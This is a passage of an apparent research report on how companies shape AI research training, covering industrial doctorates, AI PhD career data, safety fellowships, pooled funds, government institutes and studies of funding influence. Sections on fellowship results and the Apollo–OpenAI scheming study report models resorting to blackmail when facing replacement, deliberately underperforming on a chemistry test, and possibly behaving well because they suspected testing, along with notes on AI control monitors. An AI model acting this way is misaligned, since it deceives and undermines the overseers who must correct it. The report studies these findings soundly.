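People with industrial doctorates earned about 6% more than other PhDs overall, but slightly less than other PhDs within the private sector. The Danish Agency for Science, Technology and Innovation concludes that the degree raises income because it leads more people to work for private companies, which pay better. The degree did not make graduates noticeably more likely to have a job, since employment was already high in both groups.

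Even this indirect effect may partly reflect selection. Students who want to work for a company have more reason to choose an industrial doctorate, and many would probably have joined a company anyway. The evaluators matched people on work experience but not on career plans, which they had no record of.

Kuhn also studied about 270 companies that had hosted students. He compared those that had taken part in at most three projects with similar companies that had taken part in none. After the first project began, the hosts applied for more patents, and their gross profit and workforce grew faster than those of the comparison companies. Kuhn found no reliable effect on productivity, measured as the value a company creates beyond what would be expected from its capital and number of workers.

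A company that is already planning more research is more likely to hire a doctoral student, so its patents might have increased anyway. Matching companies on characteristics such as size, industry, age and region does not remove this difference in plans. Because of the limit of three projects, the results are also a poor guide to a large AI laboratory that takes many students at once.

The agency was approving a little over 60% of the programme's applications, so evaluators could improve the comparison by matching students and companies that narrowly won funding with those that narrowly missed it. Both groups would have wanted a joint project, which would reduce the selection effect.

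Both studies are also limited as evidence about AI because they cover many fields and their data end in 2006 and 2010, before companies began competing heavily for AI researchers. The Danish Agency for Science, Technology and Innovation commissioned both studies of its own programme, though the researchers reported weak or absent effects as well as favourable ones.

### CIFRE graduates' careers

The evidence on French careers is thinner. According to Yen and colleagues, a 2016 survey found that former CIFRE students had a higher employment rate and higher gross salaries than people with traditional doctorates. They do not say whether the survey compared people in the same fields or with similar work experience. This matters because salaries differ widely between the disciplines the scheme covers.

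The Danish results suggest another explanation, which is that CIFRE graduates may have higher average salaries because they are more likely to join companies, even if they earn no more than other PhDs at the same company. There is also reason for some caution about Yen and colleagues' summary, which lists higher factory productivity as a benefit of the Danish programme, although Kuhn could not establish this.

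### New AI PhDs and company jobs

Many more AI researchers move into companies than go through any joint programme. Stanford HAI tracks the first jobs of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada, using an annual survey of university computing departments. In 2010, companies hired 76 of the 154 graduates whose sector the survey recorded, or 49%. The share reached 77% in 2022 and fell to 65% in 2024, the latest figure.

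Stanford HAI also gives the 2024 share as 62.75%, in a chart. The underlying numbers suggest that both figures are correct. Companies hired 288 graduates, which is 65% of those who went into industry, academia or government, and 62.75% of a larger group that also includes people who were self-employed, unemployed or in another situation.

The share of new PhDs going to industry has fallen since 2022 because academic hiring grew. Companies hired 280 new PhDs in 2022 and 288 in 2024, while the number entering academia rose from 79 to 145. In its summary, Stanford HAI mistakenly describes the share going to industry, rather than the number, as flat. It argues that the increase in academic jobs challenges the idea of a "brain drain" from universities.

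These figures weaken the claim that universities are losing an ever larger share of new researchers. But they cover only new PhDs, so a university could hire more of them while losing its senior professors. They also group all companies together, so a graduate who joins a bank or a car manufacturer counts as going to industry but does not necessarily depend on a developer of advanced AI models.

### When professors leave

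In *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, Gofman and Jin (2024) studied what happens to students when AI professors leave. In the 2022 version of the paper, they describe searching LinkedIn for professors at North American universities who had taken company jobs or founded start-ups. They found 211 who left between 2004 and 2018, of whom 149 joined companies and 62 founded AI start-ups. One professor left in 2004, compared with 40 in both 2017 and 2018.

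Some universities lost influential researchers. By 2018, departing professors accounted for almost 19% of the citations to AI professors at the universities they left, up from about 5% between 2005 and 2011. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind hired 22 of the 211 departing professors, Amazon hired 16 and Microsoft hired 12.

Gofman and Jin then looked at 504 people who graduated from 84 universities between 2010 and 2018 and later founded AI start-ups. For each university and year, they calculated the share of AI professors who had left. They controlled for lasting differences between universities, changes that affected all of them in a given year, and each computer science department's ranking.

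They found that larger losses of tenured professors were associated with fewer student founders and less money for their companies. When a university's loss rate was one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) higher, students who graduated four to six years later included nearly 5% fewer AI founders, and their start-ups raised about 20% less early-stage funding, a decline of $1.66 million.

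Departures one to three years before graduation had no significant effect, although losing a supervisor halfway through a degree can be very disruptive. Gofman and Jin's explanation is that these students had already learned something from the professor, while those who graduated later often arrived after the professor had gone. The effect of earlier departures was stronger for students with master's degrees or doctorates, and when the departing professors worked on deep learning, the technique behind most recent AI.

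Gofman and Jin tested several other explanations. Universities that lost professors did not attract fewer doctoral students with prestigious AI fellowships, so a decline in the quality of new students is a less likely cause. There was also no similar fall in other information technology start-ups, which makes a decline of the whole university less likely. These checks make a loss of teaching more plausible, but they cannot exclude every other cause.

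The effect on the number of founders was also small in absolute terms. The average university in the study produced 0.67 AI founders a year, so a 5% fall would mean one fewer founder about every 30 years. The total number of start-ups might have risen, because the student start-ups did not include the professors' own 62 companies.

Of the 211 professors, 70 kept a university post while working for a company or running a start-up, and 141 left completely. Gofman and Jin's main measure combines the two groups, so it does not show how much a part-time professor can still teach. For joint training, it would be especially useful to know whether students fare better when a professor keeps a university post.

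### Does mobility spread knowledge?

A professor's knowledge stays in use when she joins a company. She can teach its engineers, put a method into a product and, if she keeps a university post, tell students what works in practice. Gofman and Jin acknowledge Babina and Howell's earlier finding that corporate research leads more employees to found companies. Joint programmes can also spread knowledge, since company supervisors learn about new research from their students.

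Researchers also return to universities. WASP offers grants to graduates who want to come back to Swedish academia after postdoctoral work, and two have done so. Both later won competitive grants and are building their own research groups. Because they came from postdoctoral positions, their return is evidence that WASP can bring researchers back to Sweden, but not that it can attract them back from companies. People can also leave an AI developer without returning to a university, as Tom Cunningham did when he moved from OpenAI to METR.

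The main uncertainty is what researchers would have done if they had stayed at universities. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021), a study of AI careers, found that more and more researchers were moving from universities to companies such as Google, Microsoft and Facebook. It leaves open how much public-interest research is lost as a result, and recommends studying whether researchers change topics after they move. A researcher who publishes fewer papers at a company may have built something valuable, or may have abandoned an important question that the company did not want to study.

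Researchers can take everything in the published literature to a company, but confidentiality limits what they can tell outsiders about its unreleased models. When researchers move between institutions, general skills therefore spread more easily than the detailed knowledge needed to test those models from outside.

### What papers and jobs cannot measure

Counts of papers and jobs are useful for checking whether a programme is active and whether employers want its graduates, but they are poor measures of how well students learned to do research. Paper counts depend on compute, supervisors and co-authors as well as the student's ability. They also leave out findings that a company kept confidential, so a student who found a serious fault in the company's model could appear less productive than one who made a small improvement to it.

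A graduate's job with the partner company is also hard to interpret. The company may have hired her because she is an excellent researcher, or because she knows its equipment and needs little further training. Yen and colleagues found that 68% of the graduates' thesis topics in Taiwan matched their company internship projects. This could mean that the graduates studied real problems in depth, but also that they had little practice in choosing their own.

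Most of the graduates in Taiwan thought a joint programme should have different degree requirements from a traditional doctorate, but one argued that journal publications should remain essential even though the scheme emphasised practical achievements. Journal reviewers usually have no stake in whether the company can use the result, so their judgement is a useful addition to the employer's.

Course records have similar limits. WASP's only compulsory course covers the ethical, legal and social aspects of AI, so every student has to consider how a system might harm people. But passing the course is not evidence that a student would notice such a harm in her employer's product, or report it.

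A better test of training would be for examiners with no ties to the companies to assess theses from joint and conventional programmes without knowing which was which. They could judge whether students had considered other explanations for their results, tested their methods properly and reported failures. To find out whether students had also learned to work independently, researchers would need to follow them for several years and see which questions they chose once the partner company no longer supervised them.

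## How are AI safety researchers trained, and what do developers contribute?

Many people enter AI safety research through mentored fellowships that last a few months. Charities pay for the largest independent fellowship, and some developers run their own. Developers also supply many of the independent programme's mentors and hire many of its graduates, so the two kinds of fellowship are connected despite their separate funding. Other researchers train in university groups or join government institutes.

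### Doctorates and short fellowships

A doctorate is the slowest route, taking three to six years, usually on a university stipend. The student and supervisor agree on a topic that their grants allow. One of the best-known university groups is the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, which Stuart Russell founded in 2016. Its students are short of compute, as students at most universities are.

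Doctoral graduates often go on to work for developers too. Stephen McAleer earned his doctorate at the University of California, Irvine, was a postdoctoral researcher at Carnegie Mellon, and worked at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. MATS's *Anthropic*, a page about the company's staff who mentor in an outside fellowship, describes his career. Another mentor there, Sam Bowman, is on leave from his professorship at New York University.

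MATS, a non-profit with offices in Berkeley and London, runs that outside fellowship. It has 631 graduates and more than 100 mentors. Applicants don't need a doctorate or experience in machine learning. They first take tests, which for experimental work cover research judgement and programming. Mentors then rank the applicants they want, applicants rank research groups, and MATS uses both rankings to make offers. Mentors therefore influence who enters the field as well as what newcomers study.

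Anthropic's fellowship began as a six-month pilot planned for 10 to 15 people. More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, and Anthropic is now recruiting for a four-month cohort that starts in January 2027.

OpenAI's first Safety Fellowship began on 14 September 2026 and will end on 5 February 2027. OpenAI gives each fellow a mentor from its staff and expects a substantial result, such as a paper, a dataset or a benchmark, which is a standard test for comparing models (OpenAI, 2026). According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship*, the company announced the fellowship hours after The New Yorker reported that OpenAI had dissolved two of its safety teams. Outside fellows could not replace those teams because they have no access to OpenAI's internal systems.

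The OpenAI stipend and compute figures below come from a news summary, Particle.news' *OpenAI Launches Paid Safety Fellowship for Independent AI Risk Research*. The other figures come from the programmes themselves. They include MATS's figures for its autumn cohort and Anthropic's figures, from an earlier advertisement, for the cohorts that started in May and July 2026.

| Fellowship | Length | Pay | Compute |
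|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, autumn 2026 | 10 weeks | $5,000 a month, plus housing, meals and travel | $8,000 a month |
| MATS, winter 2027 | 12 weeks | $6,400 a month, plus housing, meals and travel | Up to $16,000 a month for technical projects |
| Anthropic, May and July 2026 | 4 months | $3,850 a week | About $15,000 a month |
| OpenAI, from September 2026 | Just under 5 months | $3,850 a week | About $15,000 a month |

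The developers' weekly stipend comes to about $16,700 a month, more than two and a half times what MATS will pay this winter. MATS provides free housing in Berkeley or London, which narrows the gap. MATS fellows can also stay longer. More than 80% of those who apply for an extension get another 6 to 12 months at $7,680 a month.

A compute budget of $15,000 a month is generous for a beginner but tiny compared with a developer's. If an advanced graphics processor rents for $3 an hour, the budget covers about seven running all month. A fellow could fine-tune a small open-weight model or run thousands of tests on a commercial one, but could not train a leading model from scratch.

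Several smaller fellowships in Britain follow the same pattern. ERA runs a paid ten-week programme in Cambridge. Pivotal's *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* describes a programme whose graduates have gone to Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and research non-profits.

### Who chooses a fellow's project

In most short fellowships, mentors propose the projects. Anthropic's mentors pitch ideas to its fellows, who choose one and develop it with the mentor.

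Anthropic staff use much the same procedure when they mentor at MATS. They present their projects at the start, and fellows try some out for about a week before submitting their preferences. Each fellow joins a project in the second week. The person who pitched it becomes the main mentor and, according to MATS, makes the main decisions at key milestones. Fellows may also pitch their own ideas. A mentor who works with the Google DeepMind group at MATS, however, warns applicants not to expect to pursue their own idea.

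Mentors unaffiliated with a developer also set the direction of fellows' research. In one MATS group that studies why models might start to deceive their developers, the mentors choose the overall direction before the fellows arrive. Twelve weeks is too short for most beginners to find a good question, learn the methods and finish a paper. But the practice gives developers' staff more influence when they are the mentors.

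Some programmes let researchers choose what to study. GovAI, which studies how governments and companies should manage AI, pairs fellows with a supervisor for independent research on a topic of their choice, according to its *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track*. MATS has also launched a residency of 6 to 24 months for which applicants write their own research plan. MATS wants the residency to support long-term work that fits neither a university nor a company, and asks applicants for the two-year track why they prefer it to a doctorate.

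A developer can also pay for research without choosing the project. Google DeepMind supports an academic fellowship in genomics at the Wellcome Sanger Institute in Britain and does not direct the fellows' research. Genomics poses little commercial threat to the company, so the same independence would matter more in a fellowship that studied faults in its Gemini models.

### Shared mentors, separate money

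MATS lists 11 Anthropic mentors, nine of whom are also among the 15 possible mentors in Anthropic's advertisement for its 2026 fellowships. The advertisement credits a tenth, Jack Lindsey, with helping to mentor an earlier fellowship project. A newcomer who chose MATS to avoid working under a developer's staff would therefore also have to choose a mentor who doesn't work for a developer.

The two developers' fellowships share a research workspace in Berkeley run by Constellation, which also recruits for Anthropic's programme. Google DeepMind staff mentor a MATS group in London. MATS's *Google DeepMind* lists projects such as finding out why AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, sometimes lie about their results.

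Developers contribute very little of MATS's funding. MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists about $20.9 million in cash gifts for 2025. About 96% of the money came from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures, two philanthropies that distribute the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. No developer appears among the cash donors, but three have donated access to their models. Anthropic gave $35,000 worth in late 2024, Google gave an estimated $100,000 worth in 2025, and OpenAI gave $120,000 worth in March 2026.

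These figures leave out the developers' largest contribution, their employees' time, as well as indirect ties. Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn were both early investors in Anthropic. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is the main backer of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another MATS donor. MATS therefore receives money from people with ties to a developer, though neither investment is evidence that a donor has influenced a MATS project.

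### Where the fellows go

Anthropic says that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts joined the company to work full-time on safety. That would be at least 70 people if all 200 or so fellows had finished. Anthropic openly uses the scheme to recruit, and its 2026 advertisement sought people interested in a permanent job there.

That advertisement gave higher figures for earlier cohorts. Over 40% had received a full-time offer and over 80% had produced papers, while over 65% have published work from the fellowship according to the newer page. The programme hasn't necessarily become less successful, since some people turn down offers and recent fellows may not have had time to publish.

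MATS reports that 75% of those who graduated before 2026 now work in AI safety or security. In an earlier announcement, MATS counted more than 200 graduates across organisations including the developers Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, as well as the UK AI Security Institute, the RAND research institute and third-party evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research. This figure combines developers with the organisations that check them, so it doesn't show how many graduates went to each group.

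A few graduates have helped to build models. In a 2024 survey by MATS, one described their work as "Pretraining team at Anthropic" and another as alignment and pretraining there. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns from enormous amounts of text. Better pretraining makes a model more capable, but not necessarily safer. Anthropic's fellowship has also widened. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026), a university careers notice, lists tracks in reinforcement learning and the performance of machine-learning systems, as well as in safety, security and policy.

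Charities are paying to train people whom some of the world's richest companies then hire. One defence is that developers' safety teams would exist anyway, and it is better for them to have experienced people who care about the risks. This is persuasive if there are few other trained candidates, but less so if a developer would have trained the same people at its own expense, as Anthropic already does for its fellows.

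About 10% of MATS's earlier graduates have co-founded safety start-ups, and MATS lists Apollo Research among them. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, was a MATS fellow in the winter of 2022–23 under Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic. Apollo now tests models for developers, including OpenAI.

### The case for working closely with developers

Anthropic made much of the case for keeping safety research close to developers in a 2023 statement, *Core Views on AI Safety*. It argued that some dangers may appear only in the most capable models, and that some safety methods work only when a model is already good at reasoning. Researchers who study smaller models might therefore solve the wrong problem. On this view, a safety laboratory needs leading models, and because these are so expensive to build, the research is easiest to do inside a company that makes them.

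Supporters of this view also point to training records, such as the rules the developer used to reward the model's answers. An outsider can measure how often a finished model lies, but may need these records to find the cause.

The remaining argument for involving developers is that findings are put to use sooner. People who train a model are more likely to trust a study's results and know where to apply them if they helped design it. One Anthropic fellow developed a method that can block whole classes of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) from only a handful of examples. Anthropic says the method became a key part of its safeguards for models that might help people cause serious harm.

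Developers' fellowships usually offer little of this access. Anthropic said in its 2026 advertisement that fellows would mainly use external infrastructure, such as open-source models and the interfaces available to any customer. OpenAI's fellows receive credits for its commercial interface. Both developers contribute money, experienced mentors and perhaps a job, but the typical fellow does not get the unreleased models and training records that the argument for closeness to developers depends on.

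Fellows have nevertheless produced important results with public tools. In one study, they tested 16 leading models in simulated companies, where the models could send emails and read sensitive information. Some models from several developers resorted to harmful behaviour such as blackmail when they faced replacement or their goals conflicted with the company's. Anthropic promotes this study on its fellowship page, although its own models were among those that did so.

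Another group of fellows discovered what they call subliminal learning. They gave one model a preference for owls and had it generate lists of numbers. A second model trained on the numbers also came to prefer owls, even though the lists never mentioned them. Harmful tendencies passed between models in the same way, even after careful filtering of the data, but only when both models came from the same original model. The mentors were Samuel Marks of Anthropic and Owain Evans, who runs an independent research group.

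Developers can also adopt outside research without a shared project. AI control is the study of how to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm, for example by having a second model monitor it. The non-profit Redwood Research did much of the early work. According to *Reflections on AISI*, an insider's account of the UK AI Security Institute, no developer had such protections when the institute began its own control research. The institute's researchers simulated the defences and then attacked them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since started using such monitors.

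According to the same account, closeness to developers matters more when the safeguards being tested already exist. Developers have built safeguards against people who seek help with biological weapons, so the institute can concentrate on trying to break them, which requires the developers' cooperation. For dangers that have not yet appeared, researchers must use simulations no matter where they work.

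Safety researchers inside a company are not guaranteed compute either. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that divides its processors among customers, research to make models more capable, and safety research, so any compute given to safety must come from the other two uses. The model's starting share for safety, 5%, is an assumption, but real developers do face this competition. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had then secured to a team working on the control of highly capable AI, and it dissolved the team the following year.

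### The Apollo and OpenAI study of scheming

The best test of these arguments is *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a study that Apollo Research and OpenAI published in September 2025 and that outsiders could not have done alone. The study uses "scheming" to mean that an AI system secretly pursues goals its makers did not intend.

A scheming model would try to hide its goals, so the researchers looked for "covert actions", such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. In one example, OpenAI's o3 model read that a high chemistry score could stop its release, then deliberately got some answers wrong.

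OpenAI tried to reduce this behaviour with deliberative alignment, in which a developer writes principles and trains the model to reason about them before it acts. OpenAI's principles prohibited covert action and deception, and required the model to tell people when it could not follow their instructions. The researchers then tested the trained models on 26 evaluations, covering more than 180 situations that differed considerably from the training examples.

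| Model | Covert actions before training | Covert actions after training |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |

The rate fell by a factor of about 30 in both models, but some of this improvement may not be real. The models' reasoning often included remarks that they were probably being tested. When the researchers altered the reasoning to strengthen this belief, the models acted covertly less often, and when they weakened it, the models did so more often. The training also made such remarks more common, so the researchers could not rule out that the models had partly learned to behave well in tests.

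The study depended on two kinds of access that only OpenAI could give:

- OpenAI had to train new versions of o3 and o4-mini. Customers could use the released models but could not retrain them with this method.
- Apollo had to read the models' full reasoning. OpenAI normally shows users only a summary, which might have left out the remarks about testing.

Without this access, Apollo could still have run its tests on the released models and produced the figures in the first column of the table. It did this for models from Google, Anthropic and xAI, and found covert actions in those too. Outsiders could also have tried the training method on an open-weight model whose reasoning anyone can read. But they could not have learned whether the method worked on OpenAI's leading models, or that those models' awareness of being tested made the result doubtful.

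The study is therefore strong evidence for the argument about access. It is weaker evidence for the argument about speed, because it tested versions made for research and did not show that customers received a safer model as a result. It is also not a fully independent check, because OpenAI employees were co-authors and Apollo needed the company's agreement to publish passages of the hidden reasoning. OpenAI agreed to publish the finding that most weakened its own success, but readers cannot know whether the partners left anything out. The way Apollo and similar evaluators are paid also raises concerns about their independence.

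### Pooled funds

Developers also give money to funds that support outside researchers. A fund can reduce a donor's influence over a project, depending on who chooses the grants.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 through the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body they had founded that year. It began with more than $10 million from the four companies and from philanthropic donors: the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Eric Schmidt and Jaan Tallinn. The Meridian Institute, a non-profit organisation, ran it at first with an advisory committee of outside experts, company experts and people experienced in awarding grants. When Meridian closed in 2025, the Forum, whose members are AI developers, took over the management of the fund, and the donors stayed the same.

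The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, selects the research that its Alignment Project funds. The project started in July 2025 with £15 million for alignment research and offered grants of up to £1 million. Its partners included Canada's AI safety institute, Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, which supplied compute. By February 2026, the institute had chosen about 60 proposals from eight countries, and total funding had reached £27 million. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the total, about a fifth, and Microsoft also joined.

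OpenAI said that its money would pay for more of the projects the institute had already assessed and would not affect the selection. This separation is useful because researchers can apply without asking OpenAI to approve their question, but it is not complete. One member of the project's advisory board, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, is also on OpenAI's board. His expertise is a good reason to include him, but he should have no part in decisions about research that could embarrass the company.

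In June 2026 Google DeepMind joined Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency to offer up to $10 million, with support from Google's charitable arm. The money is for research on the risks that arise when very large numbers of AI agents interact (Google DeepMind, *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research*, 2026). Even if independent reviewers chose every grant, the funders would still have chosen the subject.

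### Government institutes in Britain, China and South Korea

Government institutes mostly hire people who have already trained elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, recruits researchers as staff, and in 2025 it advertised salaries of about £65,000 to £145,000. That is good pay for a British public body but much less than a leading developer can offer. Several of its senior staff came from developers. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, had worked at OpenAI.

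The institute's staff also mentor beginners. Cath Ge-Wang, an Oxford undergraduate on ERA's summer 2026 programme, worked with two of them on tests for models that misbehave after release. According to ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows*, she had already worked with Redwood Research and was going on to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, both American non-profits. She could gain experience at three organisations without working for a developer.

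China has spread this work across several existing bodies. In February 2025 a group of them, including Shanghai AI Laboratory and Tsinghua University, formed the China AI Safety and Development Association to represent the country in discussions with foreign safety institutes. Shanghai AI Laboratory offers a joint doctorate in model safety, the clearest programme of its kind in China, and does some of the country's most detailed safety testing.

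In July 2025 the laboratory published a risk management framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing company that advises on AI safety. It then tested recent models for seven dangers, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception and the ability to copy themselves. The framework sets a yellow line as an early warning and a red line that no model should cross. The laboratory found no model that had crossed the red line. Most had crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation, and the laboratory could not rule out that most had also crossed it for biological and chemical risks.

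The laboratory's first director, Tang Xiao'ou, had founded the AI developer SenseTime, which helped the laboratory build the InternLM language model in 2023. The laboratory still develops its own models, so its safety researchers have internal access that university groups lack and can study a model during training. But it has a conflict of interest when it compares its models with a rival's, even with state backing.

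South Korea opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a large government-funded laboratory. Kim Myung-joo, a professor at Seoul Women's University, became the safety institute's first director. At the opening, 24 companies, universities and research bodies agreed to work with it in a consortium. The companies included Naver, which develops its own large language models, and the telecommunications group KT.

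Such a consortium gives a small institute access to models, engineers and Korean-language data that it could not afford on its own. But the institute then relies on the goodwill of companies whose models it may need to criticise. The science ministry that oversees the institute is not neutral either, because it also promotes the Korean AI industry.

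## Does company funding change which questions are studied?

Company funding probably affects which questions AI researchers study, but the main studies don't prove it. They show that many academics have ties to technology companies, that companies and universities publish on different safety topics, and that university research relies heavily on company models. All of this could also happen because companies support researchers who already share their interests.

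### Telling a funding effect from a selection effect

To establish that funding changed researchers' choice of questions, a study has to show that they would have worked on something else without the money. A difference between funded and unfunded groups is not enough.

Suppose 100 research groups study AI safety. Of these, 40 test models before release and 60 study the harms that models cause once people use them. A company then funds 30 of the groups that test models and 10 of the groups that study harms:

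| | Test models before release | Study harms in use | Share testing before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funded groups | 30 | 10 | 75% |
| Unfunded groups | 10 | 50 | About 17% |
| All groups | 40 | 60 | 40% |

The company preferred to fund groups that already tested models, and no group changed its topic. The whole difference in the percentages is therefore a selection effect, and doesn't show that the company's money drew researchers away from studying harms in use.

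Suppose that over the next three years, five of the ten funded groups that studied harms switch to testing models, while every unfunded group keeps its topic. The share of funded groups that test models rises from 75% to 88%. This increase is much better evidence of a funding effect, because it is a change in the same groups after they received grants, and the groups without grants did not change. Most of the gap between funded and unfunded groups would still come from selection.

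Company funding can also change a field without any researcher switching topics. If each of the 100 groups publishes two papers a year, 40% of the papers are about testing before release. If a grant lets each funded group publish four papers instead of two, that share rises to 50%. Every researcher still studies the topic she would have studied anyway, but the company has changed what students and regulators find when they read the literature.

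To test whether company funding changes which questions are studied, an evaluator could compare groups that narrowly won a grant with groups that narrowly missed one, as Denmark could for its industrial doctorates. An evaluator could also follow researchers after a company unexpectedly closes a grant programme, but the best-known studies of AI use neither method.

### How common company ties are

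In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) looked for company ties among 267 computer science professors at the University of Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. They searched the professors' websites and CVs for grants or awards from 14 large technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They then widened the search to include professors who had worked for one of these companies or whose own graduate studies a company had helped pay for. The results cover only professors whose websites gave enough information:

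| Professors | Had a company grant or award | Had any financial tie |
|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| Working on AI | 48 of 83 (58%) | 75 of 85 (88%) |
| Published on AI ethics | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

Abdalla and Abdalla emphasise that most of the AI ethics professors had taken company money. But the share was the same among AI professors in general, so these figures are no evidence that companies singled out ethics researchers for grants. The difference in the last column is also small, at about three professors. If ethics professors had ties at the same rate as other AI professors, about 29 of the 33 would have had one, and the researchers found 32.

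Funding information was missing for another 16 ethics professors. The true share with a company grant could therefore be anywhere from 39% to 71%.

Abdalla and Abdalla's count of company-funded ethics researchers doesn't show whether funding changed what they studied, because it includes grants from any point in a career. A professor qualified as an ethics researcher by publishing one paper on ethics or social effects between January 2015 and April 2020. Someone who won a company grant for computer graphics in 2008 and wrote about biased algorithms in 2019 would therefore count as a company-funded ethics researcher. They did not compare what professors studied before and after a grant, and they say they can't prove that companies set out to influence academia.

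Their evidence on conferences bears more directly on who sets the agenda. From 2015 to 2019, all but one of the ethics workshops at NeurIPS, the leading machine learning conference, had at least one organiser with a current or recent post at a large technology company. The exception, a workshop on financial services, involved the heads of AI at four big banks. Organisers choose speakers and subjects, so they can influence what a field discusses without funding anyone's research. The count of affiliations doesn't show whether these organisers chose differently from academics.

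The four universities are also unusually wealthy, famous and close to technology companies, and Abdalla and Abdalla warn against applying the percentages to universities in general. The data are more than six years old, from before chatbots made AI safety a large commercial concern.

### Safety topics at companies and universities

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss and colleagues, 2025) is the real study most like the invented example. It compares safety and reliability research by five developers (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with that of six American universities, including Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. It uses 1,178 safety and reliability papers from a set of 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025.

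Strauss and colleagues found that the companies increasingly concentrated on pre-release work, mainly alignment and testing, and gave less attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias. They also found large gaps in work on healthcare, finance, misinformation, copyright, and persuasive or addictive features.

This is good evidence that companies have their own research priorities, but it compares employers, not funders. A Stanford professor with a Google grant counts as a university researcher. If company grants influence professors' topics, the university papers already reflect some of that influence, and the comparison would understate it.

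Part of the difference could also be a sensible division of labour. Developers are well placed to study alignment, while a university sociologist may be better at studying what happens when a hospital buys a chatbot. But she would need records of how doctors and patients use it, which the developer may hold. Strauss and colleagues recommend giving outside researchers more access to such data. Without that access, universities cannot easily take over the topics that companies neglect.

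Companies may also study some of these problems without publishing the results, so a count of papers would miss that work. For example, a developer has good commercial reasons to find out whether its chatbot makes users dependent, but it also has good reasons to keep the answer private.

Other data suggest that company-funded and publicly funded researchers draw on much the same fields. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) analysed about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences, identifying funders from the acknowledgements. Among papers with company funding, 77% of citations went to the ten fields these papers cited most. The figure was 75% for papers with public or charitable funding and 72% for papers with no recorded funding. Company-funded papers cited more linguistics, and papers with other funding cited more theory. These differences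 between broad fields are modest, but they could hide large differences within AI safety, because a paper on stopping cyberattacks and a paper on harm to workers may both count as computer science.

What researchers can afford also affects which topics they study. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues, 2023) examined a random sample of 100 papers from EMNLP 2022, a leading conference on language processing. Among papers written only by academics, 22% analysed how existing models or methods worked, compared with 11% of papers with a company author. Such analysis needs relatively little compute. Company authors produced more new datasets and models, which cost more. The academics may have preferred analysis, or they may have chosen what they could afford, in which case a shortage of money influenced their topics as much as a company grant would have.

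Only three of the 100 papers were about ethics, two by academics and one by a team with a company author, which is too few to compare the two groups.

### Citations and company tools

Company-funded papers are cited more than others. In Gnewuch and Ruas's data, the median number of citations was 86 for company-funded papers, 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for unfunded papers.

The attention a paper gets can indirectly influence what others study, because researchers build on papers they know and students choose subjects that seem active. But the citation gap may exist because companies tend to support established researchers, whose work other people already follow, and because they release tools, such as Meta's PyTorch, that thousands of later papers have to cite.

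Gnewuch and Ruas overstate some of their findings. They write that 12% of company-funded papers had a high impact, compared with 4% of papers with other funding, but they calculated these percentages by dividing each group's h-index by its number of papers, which favours small groups. The company-funded group's h-index was 570, meaning that 570 of its papers had at least 570 citations each. The other group was larger and had an h-index of 893, so its papers needed at least 893 citations to count. Gnewuch and Ruas also say that the type of funding accounts for 13.3% of the variation in citations, but the 0.133 they report is a correlation. The share of variation is the square of that number, which is under 2%.

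The paper's title also refers to the "greater insularity" of company-funded papers, meaning their tendency to cite one another. Company-funded papers cited each other about two percentage points more than other papers cited them, but this gap was even larger for papers with public funding and for papers with no funding. The data don't support the idea that company-funded researchers are unusually closed to outside work.

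Dependence on company tools is easier to see. Of the 100 EMNLP papers, 87 used a pre-trained model. Academics used these models as often as company researchers did, and companies had built nearly all of them. Aitken and colleagues also recorded the datasets and earlier results that each paper relied on most. For work published in 2022, most of these came from teams that included a company author.

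They calculate that this is more than three times what one would expect, because only 13.3% of that year's papers in the main archive of language research had a company author. The archive is a debatable baseline, because researchers at a leading conference are likely to build on other leading work, and 44 of the 100 papers sampled from EMNLP had a company author. Against a 44% baseline, companies would still be over-represented, but by much less than a factor of three.

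Aitken and colleagues write that their work is "not proof of industry capture", by which they mean companies using their influence to direct research or its findings. Proving capture would require evidence of intent or some way of knowing what researchers would have done otherwise. Researchers can also criticize a company whose model they use. A researcher who downloads an open-weight model can publish a paper about its racist answers, and the company cannot stop her. But she can study only the models that companies choose to release, which limits the questions she can ask.

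### How researchers feel the influence

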